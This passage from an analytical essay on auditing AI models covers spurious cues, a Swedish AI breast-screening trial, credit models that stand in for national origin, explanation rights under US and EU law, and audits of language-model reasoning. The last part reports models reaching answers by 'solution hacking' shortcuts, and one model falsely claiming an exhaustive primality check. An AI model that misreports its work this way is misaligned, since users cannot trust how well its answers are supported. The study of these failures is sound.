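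Many formulas fit a single case. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, as earlier research suggests common training methods do in simple models. Without the cue, the weights are 2 on *a* and 0 on *b*, because the training case contained no information about *b*, and their sum of squares is 4. With the cue, weights of 1 on *a* and 1 on *s* fit equally well and have a sum of squares of only 2. The model then predicts *a* + *s*, which equals 2*a* + *kb*.

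The cue in effect supplies an estimate, *k*, of the missing weight on *b*. The true weight is 2, and the model without the cue uses 0, so using the cue helps whenever *k* is between 0 and 4. In a new case where *a* and *b* are both 1, the right answer is 4. If *k* is 2, the model with the cue answers 4 and the model without it answers 2. If *k* is −2, the model with the cue answers 0, which is worse than 2.

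The same arithmetic shows how deleting the cue can affect groups differently. If there is a third fact, *c*, the right answer could be 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* and the cue *a* + 2*b* − 2*c*. After training on one case in which only *a* is present, a model predicts 2*a* + 2*b* − 2*c* with the cue and 2*a* without it. Deleting the cue harms people for whom *b* is large and helps those for whom *c* is large. A developer can't tell which group is larger by looking at how the cue relates to the answers in the training data.

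Khani and Liang found similar effects in small neural networks. In one experiment, they trained networks on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious cue. The results are averages over 50 runs.

| People in the photograph | Share of photographs (%) | Accuracy with the cue (%) | Accuracy without the cue (%) | Accuracy without the cue, after self-training (%) |
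|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |

Deleting the cue lowered overall accuracy by one point. Accuracy rose for the people whom the cue had misrepresented, especially the few who wore earrings without lipstick, and fell for those who fitted the pattern. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would keep the cue, and so accept a model that is wrong about two thirds of the people who wore earrings without lipstick. The experiment is therefore as much a reason to be careful about relying on overall accuracy as about deleting cues.

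The cue also carried a risk that the ordinary score did not show. When Khani and Liang set the earring information for each photograph to whichever value was worst for the model, accuracy fell from 83.5 to 66.7 per cent. If these were the only two possible results, a developer would have to be about 94 per cent sure that the cue would stay reliable before preferring the model that used it. Real changes are rarely so unfavourable, so the required certainty is probably lower.

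Much of the one-point loss was also avoidable. In self-training, the model with the cue labels a large stock of unlabelled photographs, and a new model learns from those labels without seeing the cue. The new model scored 83.2 per cent. In another experiment, the gap between models with and without the cue shrank as the labelled training data increased. The case for keeping a spurious cue is therefore strongest when labelled data are scarce and the developer has no other data to train on.

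Their experiment with Wikipedia comments shows a difficulty with relying on outcomes. The task was to recognise toxic comments, and the cue was words such as "gay". Removing these words lowered accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" by 40 points and raised it on harmless ones by 19. But some of the labels were doubtful, since human raters had marked a comment that merely called a user gay as toxic. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come from the model agreeing less with prejudiced raters. Better validation against recorded outcomes won't expose a fault that the model shares with them.

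### A trial in Swedish breast screening

Serious defenders of judging by outcomes want more evidence than a high score on old cases. They want a prospective trial, which follows new patients in ordinary conditions, and preferably a randomised one, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model. Such a trial compares the model with the fallback, and a hospital considering rejection has to choose between those two. Defenders also want separate results for different groups of patients, and monitoring after release.

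The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested a neural network called Transpara in Sweden's public breast screening programme. In one arm of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, which was standard practice there. In the other arm, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could also consult the software's findings.

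In an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI support and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In both arms, 1.5 per cent of the women screened had false positives, meaning they were recalled for further tests but did not have cancer. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per thousand with AI support and 5.0 without it, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, with no significant rise in false positives.

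Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not always a benefit. A better check is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These were 12 per cent less frequent with AI support. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was not appreciably worse. Most of the additional cancers found with AI support were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which also suggests that finding them was useful.

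Suppose an auditor had blocked the software beforehand because its heat maps made no sense to radiologists. Based on the later figures, screening would have found 1.4 fewer cancers per thousand women, and radiologists would have done nearly twice as much reading. It is hard to see how an unexplained heat map could justify risking that outcome.

The result applies to the software and the radiologists working together. A radiologist saw every examination and could disregard a score that had no visible basis, so the trial does not support leaving the software to decide alone. Accuracy alone also does not show how a model affects care, because a less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors understood when to overrule it. Only a study of doctors using the model would show this.

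Google's mammography system shows why a large retrospective study isn't enough. Researchers first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. It found 54.1 per cent of cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms and no systematic disparities between demographic groups. The researchers then ran it alongside normal care at twelve sites, without letting it affect any patient. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system counted a mammogram as suspicious. This supports the outcomes-only view's requirement that a model be tested where it will be used.

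### What the US regulator asks for

American law gives some weight to whether people can inspect a model's reasoning. Congress has excluded certain software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) lists four conditions for this exclusion: the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a clinician's decisions, and it must enable the clinician to review the basis of its recommendations independently. The first condition rules out software that reads mammograms, even if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations.

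The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the agency still focuses on whether the clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation. But Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. That is in tension with Ghassemi's findings. A clinician who can review the software's grounds may still accept a bad recommendation, and may do so more readily because the grounds are shown.

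The FDA is changing its approach to evidence for devices that need authorisation. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content (FDA, 2026). The paper outlines a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on the training of doctors. A developer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm in clinical conditions that it performs as intended, with monitoring after release in proportion to the risk. The same month, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

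These demands are mainly for evidence of performance, so the proposal is close to the outcomes view. It is not yet a requirement. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. The comparison with doctors doesn't clearly favour judging by outcomes alone, since examiners often ask medical trainees to justify a diagnosis as well as get it right.

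### Slow trials, rare cases and models with many uses

Trials take time, and software changes while they run. The British study of Google's system needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers detected at screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. Although the newer version seems better, the score determines which women get a second reader, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 is not repeating the arrangement that the trial tested. It must either wait for another trial or infer that the old result still applies.

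Cinà and colleagues add that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients, fail to reflect ordinary practice and soon become outdated. They suggest using audits to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. This would save time and spare patients from some bad models, but no trial would then show whether the auditor was wrong to discard a model. Where a safe trial is possible, it seems better to use failed audits to decide which models to try first and what to measure, rather than to exclude models altogether.

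Rare cases are a harder problem, because even a large trial contains few of them. MASAI's early analysis had about 40,000 women in each arm, and screening found roughly 240 cancers in one arm and 200 in the other. A group that made up 2 per cent of the women would have had about five and four of those cancers, far too few to tell whether the software worked for them. Even if a model has made no serious error in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be about 3/*n*, since a model with that rate would get through *n* cases without an error about one time in twenty. A model that made no fatal mistakes in 300 patients with asthma could therefore still make one in every hundred such patients.

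Monitoring after release helps catch common errors but is slow to reveal rare ones. If a fault killed one in a thousand patients in a group that makes up 1 per cent of admissions, it would cause one death per 100,000 admissions. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would wait ten years, on average, for the first death, and its staff might attribute it to the illness. An auditor who suspected the fault could test for it in an afternoon by altering the relevant entry in a few hundred records and checking how the model's output changed.

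General-purpose models cause a different problem for the view because they have no single setting in which to run a trial. The same language model may summarise medical notes, draft contracts and write software. Regulators could approve each use separately, as the FDA's proposal would for medical devices. But many such devices would depend on a foundation model, a large general model that another company supplies and may change. The National Law Review notes that device makers may therefore have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own product.

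A company that supplies a foundation model cannot test every use in advance, because it doesn't know what all the uses will be. It could forbid each use until someone has tested it, which would be stricter than most auditors propose, or permit each use until harm appears. It could also permit uses that seem similar enough to those already tested, but then it would need some idea of why the model succeeded in the tested cases, which it cannot learn from outcomes alone.

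## The case for rejecting on the grounds alone

Trials and monitoring can establish that a model is accurate and likely to stay accurate. Some people would still refuse to let a bank use a model that bases its decisions on the wrong things. They think a bank shouldn't turn someone down for being an immigrant, even if immigrants do default more often than other people with the same income and always will.

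People say similar things about insurers' pricing and about AI agents that deceive their operators, but credit is the clearest case because the law lists the forbidden reasons. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also forbids them to penalise applicants for receiving public assistance or for having exercised their rights under consumer credit law. These grounds range from national origin, which nobody chooses, to disputing a debt, which is a choice. Congress presumably protected that choice because few people would dispute a debt if lenders could refuse them their next loan for it.

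### A stand-in for national origin

A lender can use a forbidden trait without recording it. Suppose that 1,000 loan applicants have the same income, debts and payment history. Half are native-born and half are immigrants, and 80 per cent of the native-born applicants would repay, while 40 per cent of the immigrants would. (The numbers are invented, and exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple.) A model that uses only the financial facts can't tell these applicants apart. Since 600 of them would repay, its most accurate prediction is that everyone will, which is right 60 per cent of the time.

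The lender then adds phone records. Ninety per cent of the immigrants often call abroad, and 10 per cent of the native-born applicants do. Assume that these calls have no other connection with repayment.

| | Native-born | Immigrants | Would repay | Model predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often calls abroad | 50 | 450 | 220 | Default | 280 |
| Does not | 450 | 50 | 380 | Repayment | 380 |

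Accuracy rises to 66 per cent. If the lender approves everyone the model predicts will repay, then among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 180 of the 200 immigrants but only 40 of the 400 native-born applicants.

The lender could test the model on 100,000 more people and confirm the six-point gain almost exactly. It could also run a trial in which only some branches use the phone records. In those branches, 24 per cent of approved borrowers would default, compared with 40 per cent in the others. The case against shortcuts depended on whether the cue would keep predicting the answer, and here we can assume it always will. The objection holds even so, because the lender is still refusing people for being immigrants.

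The model becomes more accurate as the phone records become a better stand-in for national origin. If the records match national origin for a share *m* of each group, and *m* is at least 0.75, accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4*m*. Below that threshold, the model is more accurate without the records. With a perfect match, accuracy reaches 70 per cent, and the model sorts people only by national origin.

Every scoring system refuses some people who would have repaid, so the number of good borrowers refused can't be the whole complaint. Unlike a history of missed payments, which would normally predict default among immigrants and native-born applicants alike, the phone records don't predict repayment within either group. Immigrants who call abroad repay exactly as often as immigrants who don't, and the same is true of the native-born. The lender can learn from the records only which group an applicant probably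 belongs to.

### When the rule hurts the people it protects

If a default costs the lender about as much as it earns on a repaid loan, then giving up the phone records means it goes back to approving everyone, and 450 more immigrants get loans. But if a default costs twice as much, lending to all 1,000 applicants would earn 600 units and lose 800, so without the phone records the lender would lend to nobody. With them, it could lend to the 500 people who don't call abroad, earning 380 units and losing 240. Forbidding the phone records would therefore take loans away from 50 immigrants and 450 native-born applicants, and no immigrant would gain.

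Even in the first case the benefit is doubtful, because 270 of the 450 additional immigrant borrowers would default, and some of them might have been better off without the loan. Anyone who would reject the model on its grounds alone has to accept that the rejection will sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect.

However, the best permissible fallback may be more accurate than the old model with the cue deleted. Suppose the difference in repayment between native-born and immigrant applicants comes entirely from their job contracts. Ninety per cent of applicants with permanent contracts repay, against 30 per cent of those with temporary ones, and five in six native-born applicants have permanent contracts, against one in six immigrants. These figures produce the same repayment rates of 80 and 40 per cent. A model that used the type of contract would be right 80 per cent of the time,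 more often than a model given every applicant's national origin. It would also approve an immigrant with a permanent job, whom the phone model would probably refuse despite her 90 per cent chance of repaying.

The contract model would still refuse five in six immigrants. Contract type predicts repayment within each group, so it isn't just a stand-in for national origin, but some people would call the result discriminatory anyway. In 2026, American regulators changed their position on whether such results count as discrimination.

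### Why people need the reasons

An immigrant refused because of her phone records would probably never learn why. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that this kind of secrecy is itself a wrong. In one of its examples, Washington, D.C., introduced a model for rating teachers in 2009 and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why their colleagues had been fired.

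Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, contest mistaken or unfair decisions, and plan how to meet the rules. This interest matters especially when an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. Contesting a decision requires knowing the rule and the rationale for it, while planning requires knowing what conduct would change the result. Without that knowledge, our immigrant might pay off a debt to raise her score when the model had lowered it because of her phone calls.

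Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that giving people evidence that something is wrong is not enough. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and the applications involved personality tests. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result. Most people have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh thinks they would not have known what to make of the same evidence.

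Her argument differs from the objection to forbidden grounds. A lender could openly tell applicants that it refuses immigrants, and telling them would not make the refusal acceptable. A model that used only legitimate facts could still violate the right she describes if nobody could explain its decisions.

Vredenburgh considers a difficult objection to her view. An explanation simple enough for most people to use may misdescribe a complex model, and an accurate one may be too complex to use. The simple version could even make matters worse, because people who grasp a misleading "pseudo-explanation" will think they understand the decision. She cites work by Dimanov and colleagues on models that conceal their unfairness from several explanation methods. But banning complex models would also have a drawback, since accurate ones can help to distribute benefits fairly, a point for which she cites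 a 2002 study by Gates, Perry and Zorn of automated mortgage underwriting.

Vredenburgh replies that people usually need the general rule rather than the details of the calculation. An Australian government algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It therefore sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned little or nothing in the periods when they claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their own case. For harder cases, she proposes free experts, who would help people much as caseworkers help welfare claimants.

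If a model is still too complex to explain well, her answer depends on what it distributes. When the stakes are high and the decision imposes harms or allocates entitlements, she would rule out a procedure that gives people no opportunity to learn how to meet its rules. For other benefits, she would accept a more abstract explanation. She thinks US law treats credit as an entitlement, so on her view a lender might have to give up an accurate model because nobody can explain it.

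The Australian example makes her reply look easier than it is, because that algorithm's fault came from one simple rule. An expert trying to explain a neural network with hundreds of inputs would have to rely on the same doubtful simplifications as everyone else. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that in most cases people have no such right because it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best means to its end. The last argument has some force against the phone model. One auditor with access to the model could find the stand-in more reliably than thousands of applicants could by reading their refusal letters.

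### What American lenders may use and must disclose

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that refuses a consumer's application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty is only to explain the refusal, but a lender that can't work out why its model refused someone will have trouble complying.

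The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, once drew the stronger conclusion, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. That reading forbids using a model that lenders can't explain for credit decisions, however accurate it is. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that lenders using AI may not pick a reason from the agency's sample form if it isn't the real one.

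The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation, and a court could still reach the 2022 circular's conclusion from them.

Regulation B also restricts what information a lender may use. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against her, but it may not use any of the other forbidden traits. Predictive value can therefore help justify using age but not race or sex. The rule forbids a use of information rather than a model, since the lender can delete the variable and retrain.

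Stand-ins for protected traits are a harder case. For decades Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it burdened a protected group more than others and lacked adequate justification. The same 2026 rule removed the test. The CFPB argued that the Act's wording doesn't cover effects, and that liability for them might lead lenders to consider protected traits when designing policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, and many objectors thought the test was especially important as lenders adopt AI.

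Under the new rule, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. The National Consumer Law Center gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026 and reports that a lawsuit in federal court in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn it. Mondaq notes that lenders can still be liable for discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so a mortgage model may have to meet a stricter standard than a car loan model.

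Nobody intended the phone model to learn its cue, so the new rule would probably allow lenders to use the model for ordinary consumer loans. If an audit reveals what the cue stands for, a lender that keeps it does so knowingly, but a court might still accept that the lender wanted only the extra accuracy. Federal credit law may therefore not support rejecting the model on its grounds, and anyone who would reject it may have to appeal to state law or ethics instead.

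### European rights to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. She asked for the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and gave her a score indicating very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false and asked the EU's highest court what the company had to tell her.

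In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to avoid this duty. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

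The judgment only requires an explanation. Other provisions of the GDPR forbid certain uses of a model, though none of them bans a type of model. A company may make a fully automated decision with serious effects on someone only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the decision may be based on ethnic origin, religion, health or other sensitive data only with safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

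Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly and adversely affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a lender's employee makes the final decision. Like the judgment, Article 86 only requires an explanation.

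Under the original Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. However, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amending law has moved the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so its date may not have changed. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk under that chapter, so a borrower who invoked it before December 2027 could face a dispute about whether it applied to her yet.

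### Why the audit has to be right about the reason

The Austrian customer could tell that something was wrong because she was refused despite a good score. A more careful company could write a false explanation that fits the refusal. The lender in our example could tell every immigrant it refuses that their payment history is too short, and applicants would have no way to check this.

An auditor with access to the model could change the phone record in an applicant's file and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. The Court of Justice thought this kind of information might satisfy the GDPR. So the risk that an explanation is tidy but false is a good reason not to rely on what a lender writes, but a much weaker reason to distrust an audit that tests the model directly.

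Even a direct test can miss a stand-in for national origin. If the model can also infer it from an applicant's address and shopping, changing the phone record may have little effect on the score. The auditor would then have to compare the scores of immigrants and native-born applicants with the same finances, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Regulation B restricts lenders' use of such information but makes an exception for testing their own compliance.

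An auditor could also object to a legitimate cue. Suppose people who often call abroad tend to be supporting relatives there, and so have less money left for repayments. Phone records would then help predict default among immigrants and native-born applicants alike, and an auditor who treated them only as a stand-in for national origin would be mistaken. Many real cues probably provide legitimate information and also act as a stand-in for a forbidden trait, so someone has to decide how much of the accuracy may come from that trait.

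Mistakes about a model's grounds are hard to correct with outcome data. If someone predicts that a model will fail, a new test can show that they were wrong. Someone who rejects a credit model on its grounds alone makes no such prediction and has already granted that the model is accurate. If the audit is wrong about the grounds, no case against the model remains, and the model's good results won't reveal the mistake.

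## Whether flawed reasoning predicts wrong answers in language models

Language models seem well suited to testing whether bad reasoning leads to failure, because an auditor can compare their written reasoning with their answers in thousands of cases.

A reasoning audit matters most for a model's correct answers, because the test score already reflects the wrong ones and finding flawed reasoning behind them adds little. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and an auditor finds flawed reasoning behind 20 of the 80. People who would reject the model expect that if the wording, the patients or the format changed, it would fail on questions like those 20 but still answer most questions like the other 60 correctly. People who judge by outcomes alone doubt that the two groups would differ much.

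Most researchers have measured something easier, either how many right answers have flawed reasoning or whether flawed reasoning goes with wrong answers in the same test. The second measure could show a strong link even if the 20 doubtful successes were as durable as the other 60.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Ren and colleagues describe a flaw they call "solution hacking," in which a model gets the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut instead of the ability that the problem tests. An unusual method is not a hack if experts would accept it. To classify a solution, an auditor asks whether the shortcut replaced the step being tested or only an incidental one, and whether it bypassed the ability or exercised it in a different way. The auditor also checks whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

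One example from Ren and colleagues asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root (about 200,162), tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sequences of six primes until one gave the right product. They call this a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using number theory. They also object that the search shows only that the candidate matches the product.

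But finding six primes with the right product is enough to prove the answer, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The solution may be a poor demonstration of number theory, but someone who needed the primes could rely on them.

In one chemistry example, a model was asked to identify a thallium salt that was 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and checked that its metal content matched, but did not rule out the carbonate (87 per cent) or the nitrate (77 per cent) by working out their figures. The same habit would produce a wrong answer whenever two salts fitted the figure and the model recalled the wrong one first. In a worse case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime when it was 23² × 1867. A user who trusted that claim would have been misled about how well the answer was supported.

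To measure how common hacking is, Ren and colleagues had a panel of three language models vote on each solution, with no model judging its own work. Measured against human experts' judgments, the panel made more errors by missing hacks than by flagging sound solutions. It flagged 2.2 per cent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 per cent of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4 per cent of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, which by definition cannot be hacks. They also include solutions from some weak models, and the last two figures fall to 16.1 and 26.3 per cent when only the strongest version from each model family is counted.

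Among right answers on the competition and expert-level problems, the share flagged ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 got only about one problem in ten right, so its flagged right answers were a small share of all its answers.

### Whether flagged answers were wrong more often

Ren and colleagues' figures for each model also make it possible to work out how often its flagged and unflagged answers were right.

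| Model | All answers right (%) | Flagged answers right (%) | Unflagged answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 46 | 49 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 26 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 43 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 21 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 7 | 14 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4.1, flagged answers were about half as likely to be right as unflagged ones. For the other three models, flags barely predicted whether an answer was right. So a buyer could not assume that an audit that predicts errors in one model will do so in another, or even in the next version of the same model.

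Where flagged reasoning did accompany wrong answers, the difficulty of the problems may explain much of the correlation. A model that can't solve a problem properly is more likely to guess, and a guess at a hard problem is likely to be wrong. But guessing may not have reduced the model's chance of success, since it might also have failed if it had attempted a full derivation. Testing this would require giving the models the same problems with shortcuts forbidden.

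### What happened when the shortcuts were forbidden

Ren and colleagues tested four sets of instructions discouraging shortcuts on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, using competition and expert-level problems that gave 1,008 solutions. All four sets allowed a model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The mildest explained how the solution would be graded and permitted searching through cases when that was the intended method. The strictest required the model to state its plan beforehand and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The table splits the results into four outcomes. The shares of wrong answers and of right but hacked answers are calculated from the published figures.

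| Outcome (% of all problems) | Ordinary instructions | Mildest instructions | Strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, not hacked | 34.7 | 35.1 | 31.3 |
| Right, hacked | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | 58.5 | 47.1 | 44.2 |
| Model declined to answer | 0.0 | 13.1 | 22.5 |

Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent. Ren and colleagues argue that if the hacked answers had reflected real ability, the models would have replaced them with proper derivations, and the share of correct, unhacked answers would have risen. That share fell slightly instead, and the models mostly declined to answer. The ordinary score of 41.5 per cent therefore overstated by about 7 points how often these models could derive an answer.

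That is a good reason not to read the benchmark score as a measure of scientific reasoning. But forbidding shortcuts also eliminated some right answers that the panel had no objection to, which made up 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost in the experiment. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of right, unhacked answers fell from 41.2 to 33.0 per cent. But on the competition mathematics problems, one of the milder sets of instructions raised that share from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, so some models had been guessing at problems they could solve properly.

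The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether shortcuts make answers less reliable. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined some problems and got 43 per cent of the rest right, hardly better than before. Under the mildest instructions they got 46 per cent right, and wrong answers fell by 11.4 percentage points while right answers fell by only 1.7. Many users would welcome that trade. However, the gain seems to come largely from letting the models decline, and Ren and colleagues did not test an instruction that allowed this without discouraging shortcuts.

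The experiment also doesn't show whether hacked answers are useful. Students learn to find some integrals by guessing a function and differentiating it, which is legitimate because the differentiation proves the guess. A numerical search is good enough for an engineer who needs the root of an equation to six decimal places. Both methods include a conclusive check, but the thallium answer had none, and a user who saw only the final answer couldn't have known that. For most uses, whether the check was conclusive and whether the model was open about what it had guessed matter more than whether it used the method the examiner intended.

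### Medical calculations with prescribed steps

Flaws are easier to define when a task has a fixed procedure. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write its reasoning as a list of named steps, each with its inputs and outputs, in a format resembling computer code. A program could then check whether the model had followed the procedure. They tested this approach on medical calculations, in which the model reads a patient's notes and works out a score, either by adding up points from a list of rules or by using a formula.

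On the rule-based scores, the model was wrong more often when its reasoning was flawed. In 14 per cent of cases, it evaluated more or fewer rules than were on the list, and it got 21 per cent of these cases right, compared with 47 per cent of the others. It added up the points wrongly in 20 per cent of cases, and got 26 per cent of those right, compared with 48 per cent of the rest. Leng and colleagues found similar gaps when they prompted a larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to use the same format.

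On the formula-based scores, nearly half of the answers failed an exact check of the arithmetic, but they were right about as often as those that passed (84 per cent against 83 per cent). Small arithmetic slips probably did no harm because an answer counted as right if it was close enough to the true value. Skipping a rule, however, can change the total by a whole point or more. An auditor who rejected every answer that failed the check would have thrown out nearly half of the formula answers without improving accuracy.

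Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no list of rules. It measures how typical a sequence of steps is for the task, on the theory that unusual sequences are more likely to contain mistakes. One version worked well on the formula-based scores, where the model got 97 per cent of the most typical third of its answers right but only 72 per cent of the least typical third. On the rule-based scores, the same version gave the opposite result for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which got 32 per cent of the most typical third right and 46 per cent of the least typical third, though the difference was not statistically significant.

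On the rule-based scores, Leng and colleagues had the model retry the cases that the typicality audit flagged, but accuracy was not significantly better than with a single attempt. Retrying should have helped if these audits had been finding careless mistakes. The researchers suspect that the flagged cases may be too hard for the model. If so, the audit is useful for choosing which answers a doctor should check, but it hasn't identified a recurring flaw in reasoning that will cause failures elsewhere.

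Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, measured how many right answers to similar questions rested on faulty steps. They used a language model to check the formula, the facts drawn from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer in each solution, and gave credit only if all four were correct. Under this scoring, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent, so about three in ten of the answers previously marked right lost credit.

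Not all of these answers had seriously faulty reasoning, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the numerical tolerance. The original benchmark accepted any answer within 5 per cent of the true value, so 10.30 passed when the true value was 10.65. Under the new rule, an answer with two decimal places had to be within 0.005. The drop reflects both this change and the new checks on the formula and the patient's facts. The language model's judgements also differed from those of medical experts on about a fifth of the checks of patients' facts, although two experts differed from each other nearly as often.

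Stepwise scoring is more clearly useful for repairing a model. Wang and colleagues gave the models the correct formulas and had a computer program do the arithmetic, which raised GPT-4o's stepwise score on the formula questions from 43.9 to 64.4 per cent. They consider passing their benchmark necessary, though not sufficient, for clinical use. But their results don't show that a model that reaches the right value through a faulty step will make more errors with real patients than an equally accurate model with fewer faulty steps.

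### Changing the questions

Other researchers have altered medical questions to see whether models still answer correctly, which is closer to what the forecast is about. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. All six models tested did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the least, from 63 right answers to 57, while Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 55 to 29.

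Another of the six models also started with 63 right answers but fell to 40. The ordinary score did not show this difference from DeepSeek-R1, which supports the view that models with equal scores can differ in ways that matter.

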